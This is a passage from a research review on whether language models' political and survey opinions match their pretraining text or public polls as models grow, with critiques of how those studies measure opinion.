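| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | 0.17 | 1 |
| More environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Liberal society | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Liberal economic policy | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 | −1 |
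| Restrictive financial policy | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 | −1 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 | −1 |

The imaginary model uses only the direction of the Pile's political lean, yet its correlation with the Pile is 0.90. A high correlation across these issues may therefore reflect little more than a shared left-wing lean.

The same model's answers show why a correlation can't establish that opinion distributions match. On migration, 46% of the Pile's documents that take a position favour restrictions, while the model never does. Averaged over the eight policies, the model's share of supporting answers differs from the Pile's by 33 percentage points. The correlation doesn't reflect these gaps because it doesn't depend on the average or spread of either set of support rates. If the text supports three policies at rates of 45, 50 and 55% and a model supports them at 5, 50 and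 95%, the correlation is exactly 1.

A model that reproduced the text distribution would support each policy about as often as the text does. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues test for this, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the convergence claim. They would need a measure such as total variation distance, and would have to weight each document by its length and by how often training repeated it.

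The four pretraining texts correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Choosing models with separate training texts ruled out shared documents as the explanation for their similar politics. But because the texts are so alike, Falcon2 would probably correlate with Olmo 3's text about as well as with its own.

### Do base models have political views?

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models. On most tests, most of the models scored left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, about where random answers would have put them. If the lean came from pretraining text, the base models should already have shown it, so these results suggest that it comes from post-training and that the pretraining text may matter little.

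However, Rozado considers the base-model result inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, often because they were incoherent. A program matched the usable replies to the tests' options, and for base models it agreed with Rozado's reading only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models. Rozado also thinks the base models scored near the centre because strong answers in both directions cancelled out.

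A model that rarely responds to the content of a question will look close to neutral whatever it has learned. Suppose the training text would lead a base model to choose the left-wing option 70% of the time, but the model responds to the question's content in only a quarter of its replies and otherwise picks at random between the two options. It will choose the left-wing option 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 55% of the time. This could also plausibly explain the nearly uniform survey answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got from base models.

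Averaging over many prompts can recover a weak signal of this kind. With 2,160 answers per statement, Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model had significant stances on six of the eight issues, in the same direction as the post-trained versions. At least in this model, the lean precedes post-training. Evidence from several model families would be stronger, but Olmo 3 was the only one of the three that they could follow through every stage. Developers now often mix instruction-style text into late pretraining, so a recent base model is also a less pure test of web text than GPT-3 was.

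Rozado also mentions the possibility that models pick up a political lean in pretraining but can express it only after fine-tuning teaches them to answer questions. Settling this requires an experiment that varies the pretraining text and keeps the fine-tuning the same, rather than a comparison of finished models.

### Experiments that change the text

Early experiments of this type used small models. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues further trained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from a single outlet, such as Fox News or the *New York Times*. Each copy then filled in the blank in sentences such as one saying that closing most businesses was "[blank]" to address the outbreak. The researchers measured how much the extra training had changed the probability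 of "necessary" and its synonyms.

The researchers compared these scores with the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. Predictions were better when more of the audience followed the news closely. The result depends on counting synonyms, since the correlation fell to 0.19 without them. People also choose news outlets that suit them, so the coverage may not have changed anyone's mind. But the researchers chose the text each copy of BERT was trained on, and this training moved its predictions toward the views of people who got their news from the same outlet.

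In a similar experiment, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained small models further on left-wing or right-wing news and social media posts. The models' scores on a political test generally shifted toward the politics of the text, though often not by much. The training also affected their performance on practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

Rozado further trained two versions of a much larger model, GPT-3.5, one on about 34,000 left-leaning passages and the other on about 32,000 right-leaning ones. The two versions then scored on opposite sides of the political tests. But the passages included ready-made partisan answers to political questions as well as magazine articles and book excerpts, so the versions may have learned mainly from the answers.

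Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They chose Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters because it had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, date and length
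- ordinary web pages of similar length

Waight and colleagues then gave every version the same fine-tuning on English instructions, so differences between versions can't come from the fine-tuning data. They asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used another model to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a version without the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the answer in Chinese was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the version trained on web pages answered that it was.

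This is good evidence for the possibility Rozado raised. Opinions in pretraining text can survive fine-tuning on unrelated instructions and appear in a chat model's answers. The size of the effect in ordinary training is harder to judge. Models tend to retain more of what they were trained on last, and here the political text came at the end of pretraining. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so it can't show whether the model's opinions came to match the proportions in the text.

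The study also complicates the idea that a model learns the views of the people who wrote its training text. In a large public collection of web text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. The rate was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the material, so a few officials' words appeared in millions of documents. This is an extreme case of the problem that prolific writers make up more of the training text.

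Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Waight and colleagues asked the same political questions in Chinese and English and found that the Chinese answers were usually more favourable to China's government. This was true in 73% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and in 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues describe this as an increase with model size, but it could equally come from changes in post-training or in the training data, which the companies don't publish. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, which makes the influence of the text hard to isolate.

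### Popular falsehoods

An early form of the convergence claim was about facts rather than politics. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin and colleagues, contains questions with popular but false answers about subjects such as health, law and superstitions. Larger models did worse on it, which Lin and colleagues suggested was because larger models are better at predicting text, including common misconceptions. One of their comparisons nearly held the training text constant, because the research group EleutherAI had trained models of several sizes on the Pile. The version with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form, so they hadn't become worse at answering questions in general.

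The design of the test probably exaggerates the trend. An answer that makes no false claim counts as truthful, even if it is irrelevant or evasive, and small models gave many such answers. Lin and colleagues also built part of the test by discarding questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right. That put the model at a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why the trend also appeared in the EleutherAI models.

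The trend did not last. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting text and also more truthful. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that post-training then greatly improved its score. The training text contains debunkings as well as myths, and a good model learns both. Which one it repeats depends on the prompt and on what post-training rewards. Developers can reward the correct answer to a factual question, but there is no agreed answer to whether taxes should rise. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor guide to how political opinions will change as models grow.

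### Varying size while holding the text fixed

None of these studies of political text varies a model's size while holding its training text fixed, and there seems to be no 2026 study that does. The three model families that Ceron and colleagues compared are similar in size and were trained on different documents. Pythia is the largest and has the lowest correlation with its text, but it is also the oldest and was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, a small fraction of Olmo 3's total. Xu and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3, but without access to Meta's training text. Ziems and colleagues varied training compute under controlled conditions, but compared their models with surveys, not the training text.

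The materials for such a study already exist. The Pythia series includes models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, and its developers saved copies of each model throughout training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) computes word probabilities for Pythia models at 20 points in training. For each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, it uses ten models that differ only in their random starting conditions. Comparing ten such models would show how much political stances vary by chance, which matters if the differences between sizes are small.

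The main difficulty would be finding a way to question the models. Even the largest Pythia model gave many unusable answers, so an apparent improvement with size might only mean that larger models are better at taking tests. Researchers could avoid this by taking passages from the Pile's test set and cutting them off just before the writer takes a position. They could then compare the probability a model gives to a supportive or an opposing continuation with how often writers of similar passages take each position. Even small models could attempt this task because models are pretrained to continue text. This method would also compare the shares of supportive and opposing positions directly, and a larger model that had moved closer to its training text would have a smaller total variation distance from it, not just a higher correlation.

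## Whether larger models' answers come closer to public opinion polls

Polls allow a more direct test of the convergence claim because they measure what people think. If larger models converge toward the surveyed public, their default answers should match poll results better than smaller models' answers do. Published comparisons show no consistent improvement with size. In the best-known study, the smallest model's answers were closest to the public's, but after a small change to the prompt, those of a model 500 times its size were closer. Much of the variation in scores comes from how models handle lettered options and how divided each group of people is.

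### Nine models and 1,498 questions

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021. Its 1,498 questions cover subjects from guns to family life, and it includes the answers of US adults as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Mormons, widowed people and those earning over $100,000. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. They scored the match between two sets of opinion distributions as

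A(D₁, D₂) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all questions q in the set Q, W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, not counting refusal. This is the 0-to-1 score for a single question, averaged over the whole set. The table gives each model's score with political moderates, one of the groups that the base models matched best. For the last column, the researchers repeated the test with each question's options in a random order.

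| Model | Parameters | Training | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | 350 million | Base | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Base | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | 17 billion | Base | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21) | 178 billion | Base | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | 17 billion | Human feedback | 0.804 | 0.796 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | not listed | Human feedback | 0.706 | 0.655 |
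| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Human feedback | 0.716 | 0.670 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Human feedback | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Human feedback | 0.705 | 0.687 |

Ada and davinci both belong to the GPT-3 family, so comparing them is a fairly good test of the effect of size, and ada, the smaller model, scores higher. The larger of AI21's two base models is ten times the size of the other but scores only 0.004 higher, and it loses that lead when the options are in random order. All these gaps are small. On a four-option question, a difference of 0.03 equals moving 9% of the answers to the next option.

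The order of the base models also depends on the prompt. On 500 questions that divide Americans, ada scored 0.826 for similarity to the views of the whole public and davinci 0.793. When the researchers added a short instruction and a dummy question showing the answer format, ada's score hardly changed, at 0.832, but davinci's rose to 0.852. The same addition reversed the order of AI21's base models, putting the smaller one ahead. The gap between OpenAI's base models and its feedback-tuned ones survived such changes, but the order by size did not, although Santurkar and colleagues say that the ranking of models stayed intact.

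None of the models' answers came very close to public opinion. Even the least typical of the 60 groups had opinions closer to those of US adults as a whole than any model did. On most topics, the gap between the models and the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

### Lower scores after human feedback

OpenAI's feedback-tuned models matched public opinion polls much less closely than its base models did. Unlike the base models, most of the tuned models were closest to the views of liberals and of wealthier, more educated people.

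The tuned model text-davinci-003 was farther than davinci from both liberals and conservatives, but the gap was larger for conservatives. It scored 0.721 with liberals, compared with davinci's 0.774, and 0.683 with conservatives, compared with davinci's 0.773. On religion, however, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

The scores were low mainly because text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. The score heavily penalises such certainty when people disagree, so a model that correctly identifies the most common opinion can score lower than one that gives every option equal probability. On Pew's question about confidence in journalists, a model that always gave the public's most common answer, "a fair amount", would score 0.74, while one that gave every option equal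 probability would score 0.91.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison after shifting almost all of each group's answers to its most common choice, to separate the model's certainty from its political lean. Text-davinci-003 then closely matched liberals and moderates. Its answers reflected something of these groups' majority views but not how much their members disagreed. Training on the answers that raters prefer typically has this effect.

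### International polls

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries. Their question set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, which the company had trained with human feedback and with Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide the training. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

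JS(p, q) = √[½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)], where m = (p + q)/2

The formula compares each distribution with the average of the two. Unlike KL divergence, the distance is always finite and the same in both directions.

The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. As in OpinionQA, its answers were often concentrated on one option far more than people's were. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

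When the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers became most similar to that country's. But although the average score improved, some of the answers reflected crude stereotypes. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% by default. When asked to answer as a Russian, it raised this to 73.9% and gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen that answer.

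In an earlier study, asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) got a different result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions. Using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The average match score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the prompt was in Chinese, while using Spanish made almost no difference for Uruguay.

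The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions, and they measured the probabilities of the answer options. Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations, asked models to state percentages, and tested mostly newer models.

Durmus and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, but they varied the amount of human-feedback training. They were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

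### Option letters and their order

A more basic problem is that a model's multiple-choice answers may have little to do with the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this when they put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, which ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million respondents.

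Some census questions split the population almost in half, such as the one about a person's sex. On others, such as whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, nearly everyone answers no. A model that reproduced the population's answers would have high entropy on the first question and low entropy on the second. Instead, each base model had about the same entropy on every question, and that entropy rose roughly with the logarithm of the model's size.

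The researchers traced this to letter bias, which they measured as

A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options and the probability is an average over different orders of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always chose A would have an A-bias of 0.5. Small models came closest to this extreme. The researchers suspected that they favoured "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I" instead.

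A preference like this can easily look like an opinion. For example, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) takes a World Values Survey question about the importance of religion in a person's life and presents the options in both directions, so that "1" means "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. A model that favours the first option would seem devout in the first version and secular in the second.

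To remove the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options, up to a cap of 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers and 50 for OpenAI's models. Suppose a small model picks option A 80% of the time and a large one 60%, whatever A stands for. If "male" is option A, their answers have an entropy of 0.72 and 0.97 bits, and the large model looks much closer to the real population. If "female" is option A, the shares are reversed. Averaged over both orders, each model answers "male" half the time, and the difference between them disappears.

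The same thing happened with the real base models, which all gave nearly uniform answers. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census overall, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That last comparison is a strict test, because a model can be closer to uniform than to the population and still predict people's answers much better than a uniform guess would. Suppose 90% of people answer no, and a model gives no a probability of 65%. By total variation distance, the model is 0.15 from uniform and 0.25 from the population, but a uniform guess is 0.40 from the population. GPT-4's result therefore shows that it stayed near the uniform distribution on most questions, which doesn't mean it had no information about Americans' views.

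### Why the most divided group looks best represented

If models give nearly equal probability to every option, they will be closest to whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. The following invented example compares three groups on a question with four ordered options. One model has learned nothing about the groups' views and gives each option 25%. Another has learned some of the views of the united group, whose members mostly agree, and gives the options 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

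| Group | Shares (%) | Entropy (bits) | Distance from uninformed model | Distance from informed model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 20, 30, 30, 20 | 1.97 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| Leaning | 10, 20, 40, 30 | 1.85 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| United | 5, 10, 25, 60 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

On Santurkar and colleagues' scale, which is based on Wasserstein distance, the uninformed model scores 0.97 with the divided group and 0.70 with the united one. The model has no information about any of the groups, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that people like those in the divided group wrote most of its training text.

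The informed model has moved farthest toward the united group but still matches that group worst. Only the last column shows what the model has learned, because it compares the model with a uniform guess for each group separately. Rankings of groups by raw score omit this comparison.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models seemed to represent it. This was true of US states in the census survey and largely true of the groups in OpinionQA and the countries in GlobalOpinionQA. In the Pew polls, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most even answers within their categories of income, ideology and religion, and the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study matched these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people have the least even answers within their categories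 of age and marital status, and the models matched them poorly.

Base models may still imitate similar pools of web writers, but these scores can't show it.

Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models matched Mongolian opinion surprisingly well, and suggested that the models might have learned about the country indirectly, through regional media or text in other languages. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions for how well an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters matched local opinion, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The model's stated percentages were flatter than people's real answers, and they fit Mongolia well because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options. When the researchers combined these percentages with the model's probabilities for the answer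 letters, which are much more concentrated, Mongolia fell to tenth.

### How far the criticism reaches

Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options to test whether their order affected the results, and reported that the overall trends held. Compared with the whole public, ada then scored 0.814, davinci 0.804 and text-davinci-003 0.682. However, they used only one random order per question, which tests whether the results depend on the original order but does not remove order bias from a model's answers.

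The difference can be large. Suppose a model has no opinions and always picks A. If the four answers to the journalist question appear in one random order, it gives all its probability to whichever answer comes first. It then scores 0.46, 0.74, 0.76 or 0.54 depending on the answer, or 0.63 on average. If the researchers instead average its answers over all orders before scoring them, the distribution is uniform and the score is 0.91.

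Shuffling the answer options also reduced ada's lead over davinci among moderates from 0.030 to 0.011, so option order explains much of the smaller model's apparent advantage. It's unclear what explains the rest. Letter bias was usually strongest in small models, which should have lowered ada's score.

After shuffling, base models still matched largely the same groups best, but this does not answer the criticism. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models came closest to groups with divided opinions both before and after correcting for order, so their explanation predicts a stable ranking. The liberal lean of text-davinci-003 is more likely to be a real effect. Shuffling widened the gap between its scores with liberals and conservatives from 0.038 to 0.047, which counts against Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' suggestion that order bias might have produced the lean.

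The critique is also limited in scope, since it mainly concerns the probabilities of option letters in prompts that don't specify whose view to give. A model might still predict a named group's answers, and its predictions might improve with size. The questions in the main test also ask for facts about a person, such as their age or job. A model given no information about the person has no particular basis for favoring one answer, so assigning the options nearly equal probabilities is less of a failure there than on a question about abortion. But the researchers got very similar results with opinion polls. Eight other prompts, including some that instructed the model to answer as a member of a US household, also made little difference.

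In a further test, they had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each new answer depending on the earlier ones. A simple classifier could tell these questionnaires from real ones with more than 90% accuracy for every model. This test is stricter than matching each question separately, because a person's answers are related. A 12-year-old, for instance, is unlikely to be a veteran. Using the World Values Survey in five countries, Libovický (2026) similarly found in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that a model can agree well with people on average without reproducing the relationships between their answers.

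Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, post-training seemed to bring answers closer to the census. On the Pew questions, when the options were in their original order, the link between a group's entropy and its score did not hold for three post-trained models: Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models. These three had the most pretraining compute in that comparison. The evidence therefore can't support the claim that models of any size will answer uniformly.

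Recent post-trained models have the opposite problem and are too certain of their answers. Liu and colleagues measured entropy on a scale where 1 means completely even answers. People's answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. When three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters answered as a typical person from each country, the probabilities of their option letters had an average entropy of only 0.17 to 0.51. These models' answers are not close to uniform, but a score that depends heavily on entropy can still mislead, because it now penalises them for being too certain.

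### What other studies find about size

If larger models answered surveys more like people do, they might also react more like people to the wording of a question. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew polls. Some of the changes they made to questions are known to affect people, who tend to agree with statements they are given and, in written surveys, to favour options near the top of the list. Other changes, such as typos and scrambled letters inside words, shouldn't affect people's answers. The researchers collected 50 answers per question from nine models, including Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

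No model reacted like people to all five kinds of wording change, and all of them reacted to some of the harmless ones. The 70-billion-parameter base model behaved most like people and came closest to the public's opinion distributions, which gives some support to the convergence claim. But for most kinds of wording change, the effect did not grow or shrink consistently with size across the Llama 2 models.

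In other models, too, there was only a weak link between matching public opinion and reacting to question wording as people do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the public about equally well but reacted very differently to the wording. Human-feedback training made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to wording changes that affect people's answers and more sensitive to typos. When a typo or scrambled word significantly affected both a base model and its chat version, the chat version's answers usually changed more, and the average effect was 81% larger.

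*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, reports that larger and more heavily post-trained models generally score higher on socially desirable values. This could bring a model closer to the public on a question where most people give the socially desirable answer, but the model could also end up giving that answer much more often than people do. If 70% of people say that helping strangers is very important, a model that goes from saying so 50% of the time to 70% has converged, but one that continues to 98% is farther from the public than when it started. The review groups size with post-training, so the trend may owe little to size.

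Differences between models can be too small to measure reliably. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examined 12 models on questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. In 42% of 117 combinations of model and question, random variation and changes to the prompt affected the answers more than the choice of model did. The models still clustered near Western countries, so the broad result seems sound. But gaps of a few hundredths between small and large models, like those in OpinionQA, could easily come from the prompt.

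Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common measures of how far a model's answers are from people's, mean-squared distance and KL divergence. A larger model could therefore be closer to the public than a smaller one by one measure and farther away by the other.

Comparisons of the latest models rarely isolate size. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 with the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. These models come from different companies and differ in data and post-training as well as size, so even a clear ranking would not show why one model came closer to the survey results than another.

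The best evidence that larger models match public opinion more closely comes from Liu and colleagues' 2025 study. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters and found that larger versions matched countries' opinions better, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the only exception. When they shuffled the answer options, the countries each model matched best barely changed, and the country scores before and after shuffling had a correlation of 0.97 or higher for every model tested. This suggests that letter bias had little influence, but the ranking would be just as stable if it reflected how divided opinion is within each country.

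The study used the average of all countries' answers as a simple baseline, but did not report how well a uniform guess would do. The answers of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and the multilingual model Aya 23 were farther from every country's answers than this average was. Even DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did worse than the average for most countries. GPT-5 had the highest mean score, 0.862.

The Qwen models also stated percentages instead of answering the survey themselves, so the larger ones may just have had more knowledge of public opinion. *Speak vs. Know* used a similar prompt, which told models to base the percentages on their understanding of how people may respond. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests without a named country, a model's most probable answer matched its highest-percentage option on only 56 to 68% of questions, depending on the model.

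The Qwen2.5 models had also been post-trained, which may affect small and large models differently. To find out how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, researchers need base models that share data and design and differ only in training compute.

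## What happens to predicted opinions when only training compute grows

In July 2026, Ziems and colleagues published a study of base models with the same design and training text but different amounts of training compute. As compute grew, the models got steadily better at predicting how named groups answer the World Values Survey. This is the best evidence so far that scale improves predictions of opinion. Every prompt named the group whose view to give, so the study tested steering and not the answers models give by default. The gains were uneven across countries. The trend doesn't support the forecast that errors will soon approach zero.

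### One design and one training text

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) had already trained the 85 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. All use the Qwen3 architecture and learned from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. At six operations per parameter for each token, a budget of 10^20 can train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion. At each budget, a model of intermediate size has the lowest loss and is called compute-optimal.

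Ziems and colleagues fitted their trend only to the compute-optimal points, so it uses far fewer than 85 observations. The models at those points are also small. The compute-optimal model for the largest budget would have about 0.9 billion parameters, based on Besiroglu and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The prompt looks like a half-finished questionnaire. In one example, the respondent is a working-class millennial woman in rural Bangladesh who has a primary education and considers religion very important. The next question is how important family is in her life, followed by four lettered options and no answer. Ziems and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the options with the real answers of people who share all seven traits. They kept only questions that at least 30 people in a group had answered, which left 17 countries and regions, including Canada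 but not the United States or Western Europe.

The KL divergence between the survey and the models fell as compute grew in all 17 places. Overall, compute accounted for 85% of the variation in the divergence (r² = 0.85). The figure was 97% for predicting choices in psychology experiments and 88% for predicting how Americans in a long-running study would answer its latest questionnaire. An r² measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope, so these figures show that the improvement is regular but don't measure its size. *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets on human behaviour, also shows predictions improving with the logarithm of model size.

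### Option letters again

Some of the improvement could come from models getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. Ziems and colleagues don't report shuffling the options, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that bias toward particular answer letters was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The compute-optimal models here are in that size range.

Losing a bias toward one answer letter can greatly reduce a model's divergence from human opinion. Suppose a small model gives option A 55% and the other three options 15% each, whatever the question. On Pew's question about confidence in journalists, its divergence from US adults is 0.80 bits. A larger model that has lost the letter bias but has learned nothing about Americans' opinions gives each option 25%. Its divergence is 0.21 bits, almost three quarters lower.

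The study does use a more careful scoring format than most. Held and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole options, such as "A. Very important", instead of the letters alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, scale explained 61% of the variation in loss with this format and 28% with letters. But smoother trends don't mean less letter bias. The probability of a whole option is

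P("A. Very important") = P("A") × P(". Very important" | "A")

The prompt has just listed the words that follow each letter, so a model that has learned to copy will give the second factor a value close to 1 for every option. The letter's probability therefore still determines the result.

The six answered questions before the survey question probably help more, because they show even a weak model how to respond. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, a single dummy question put the larger OpenAI model ahead of the smaller one. Finding out how much of the trend reflects knowledge of the groups would still require a test with shuffled options.

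### Larger models and unequal gains

The controlled models are too weak to show how useful bigger ones will be, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These include versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi, all released in 2024 or earlier. They differ in training text and design as well as compute, so comparing them by size alone is misleading.

Instead, the researchers compared the models by general ability. They combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills into one number, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the scores as possible, which was 62%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) developed this approach with about 100 public models. According to that paper, model families differ mainly in how efficiently they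 convert compute into ability, so a common ability score puts them on one scale.

General ability matters more for some countries than for others. It accounts for 60% of the variation in how well the models predict Canadians' answers, but 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Everyday common sense matters most for Canada. Scores on two common-sense tests had correlations of −0.78 and −0.73 with the divergence between the models' predictions and Canadians' answers, compared with −0.38 for programming.

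Among the controlled models, compute accounts for 90% of the variation in the divergence for Myanmar, so the low figure doesn't mean that compute fails to help there. The link is weak only among the 35 models whose training texts differ. This is probably because any large English corpus contains plenty about Canada, so a more able model predicts Canadians better whoever trained it. Text about Myanmar is scarce, and how much of it a developer happened to include may matter more than the model's general ability.

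The best of the 35 models had an average divergence of 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Whether these are good results depends on the uniform baseline, which Ziems and colleagues don't report. For a question with k options, the divergence of a uniform guess from the survey shares p is

KL(p‖uniform) = ln k − H(p)

with the entropy H(p) in nats. In Liu and colleagues' data, people's answers to the World Values Survey had an average entropy of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is completely even. With four options, a uniform guess would then diverge by 0.23 × ln 4 = 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. By this rough estimate, the best model might predict Myanmar no better than ignorance would. Groups defined by seven traits are probably more united than whole countries, which would make the uniform guess worse and the models look better. The true baseline could fall on either side of 0.48.

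### What city names can show about authors

Ziems and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the training text. To test this, they counted mentions of each region's ten largest cities in a one-billion-token sample of DCLM, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hamilton and Hyderabad. Canada's cities appeared 27,107 times, China's 15,235, India's 12,601 and Myanmar's 761. General ability explained more of the variation in results for regions whose cities appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

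The paper lists counts for only eight of the 17 regions. With eight points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Some of the counts are also doubtful because the place names are ambiguous. Ariana is a suburb of Tunis but also a common first name, and Lebanon and Libya each have a city called Tripoli.

Even with perfect counts, how often a text names a place is a poor measure of how many of its authors live there, since an American sportswriter can name Toronto every week. Libya's cities appear slightly more often than South Korea's in the sample. This might reflect foreign reporting on Libya's wars or the confusion over Tripoli, and it is unlikely to mean that Libyans wrote more of the English web than South Koreans did. A model could learn about Libyans' opinions from text by Libyans or by foreign reporters, but the reporters describe Libyans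 from outside. The counts do support the narrower claim that models predict people better when their training text mentions those people's surroundings more often.

The counts also bear little relation to population. India has about 35 times as many people as Canada, yet Canadian cities appear twice as often as Indian ones, or about 75 times as often per inhabitant.

Held and colleagues have evidence more closely related to authorship. They measured how well the controlled models predict writing from the International Corpus of English, a collection of comparable texts by educated people in different countries. The models got better at predicting every national variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap in prediction performance between Canadian and US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5%, depending on the training corpus. The gap with US English widened by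 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country when the texts were collected, with a coefficient of 0.82 to 0.84.
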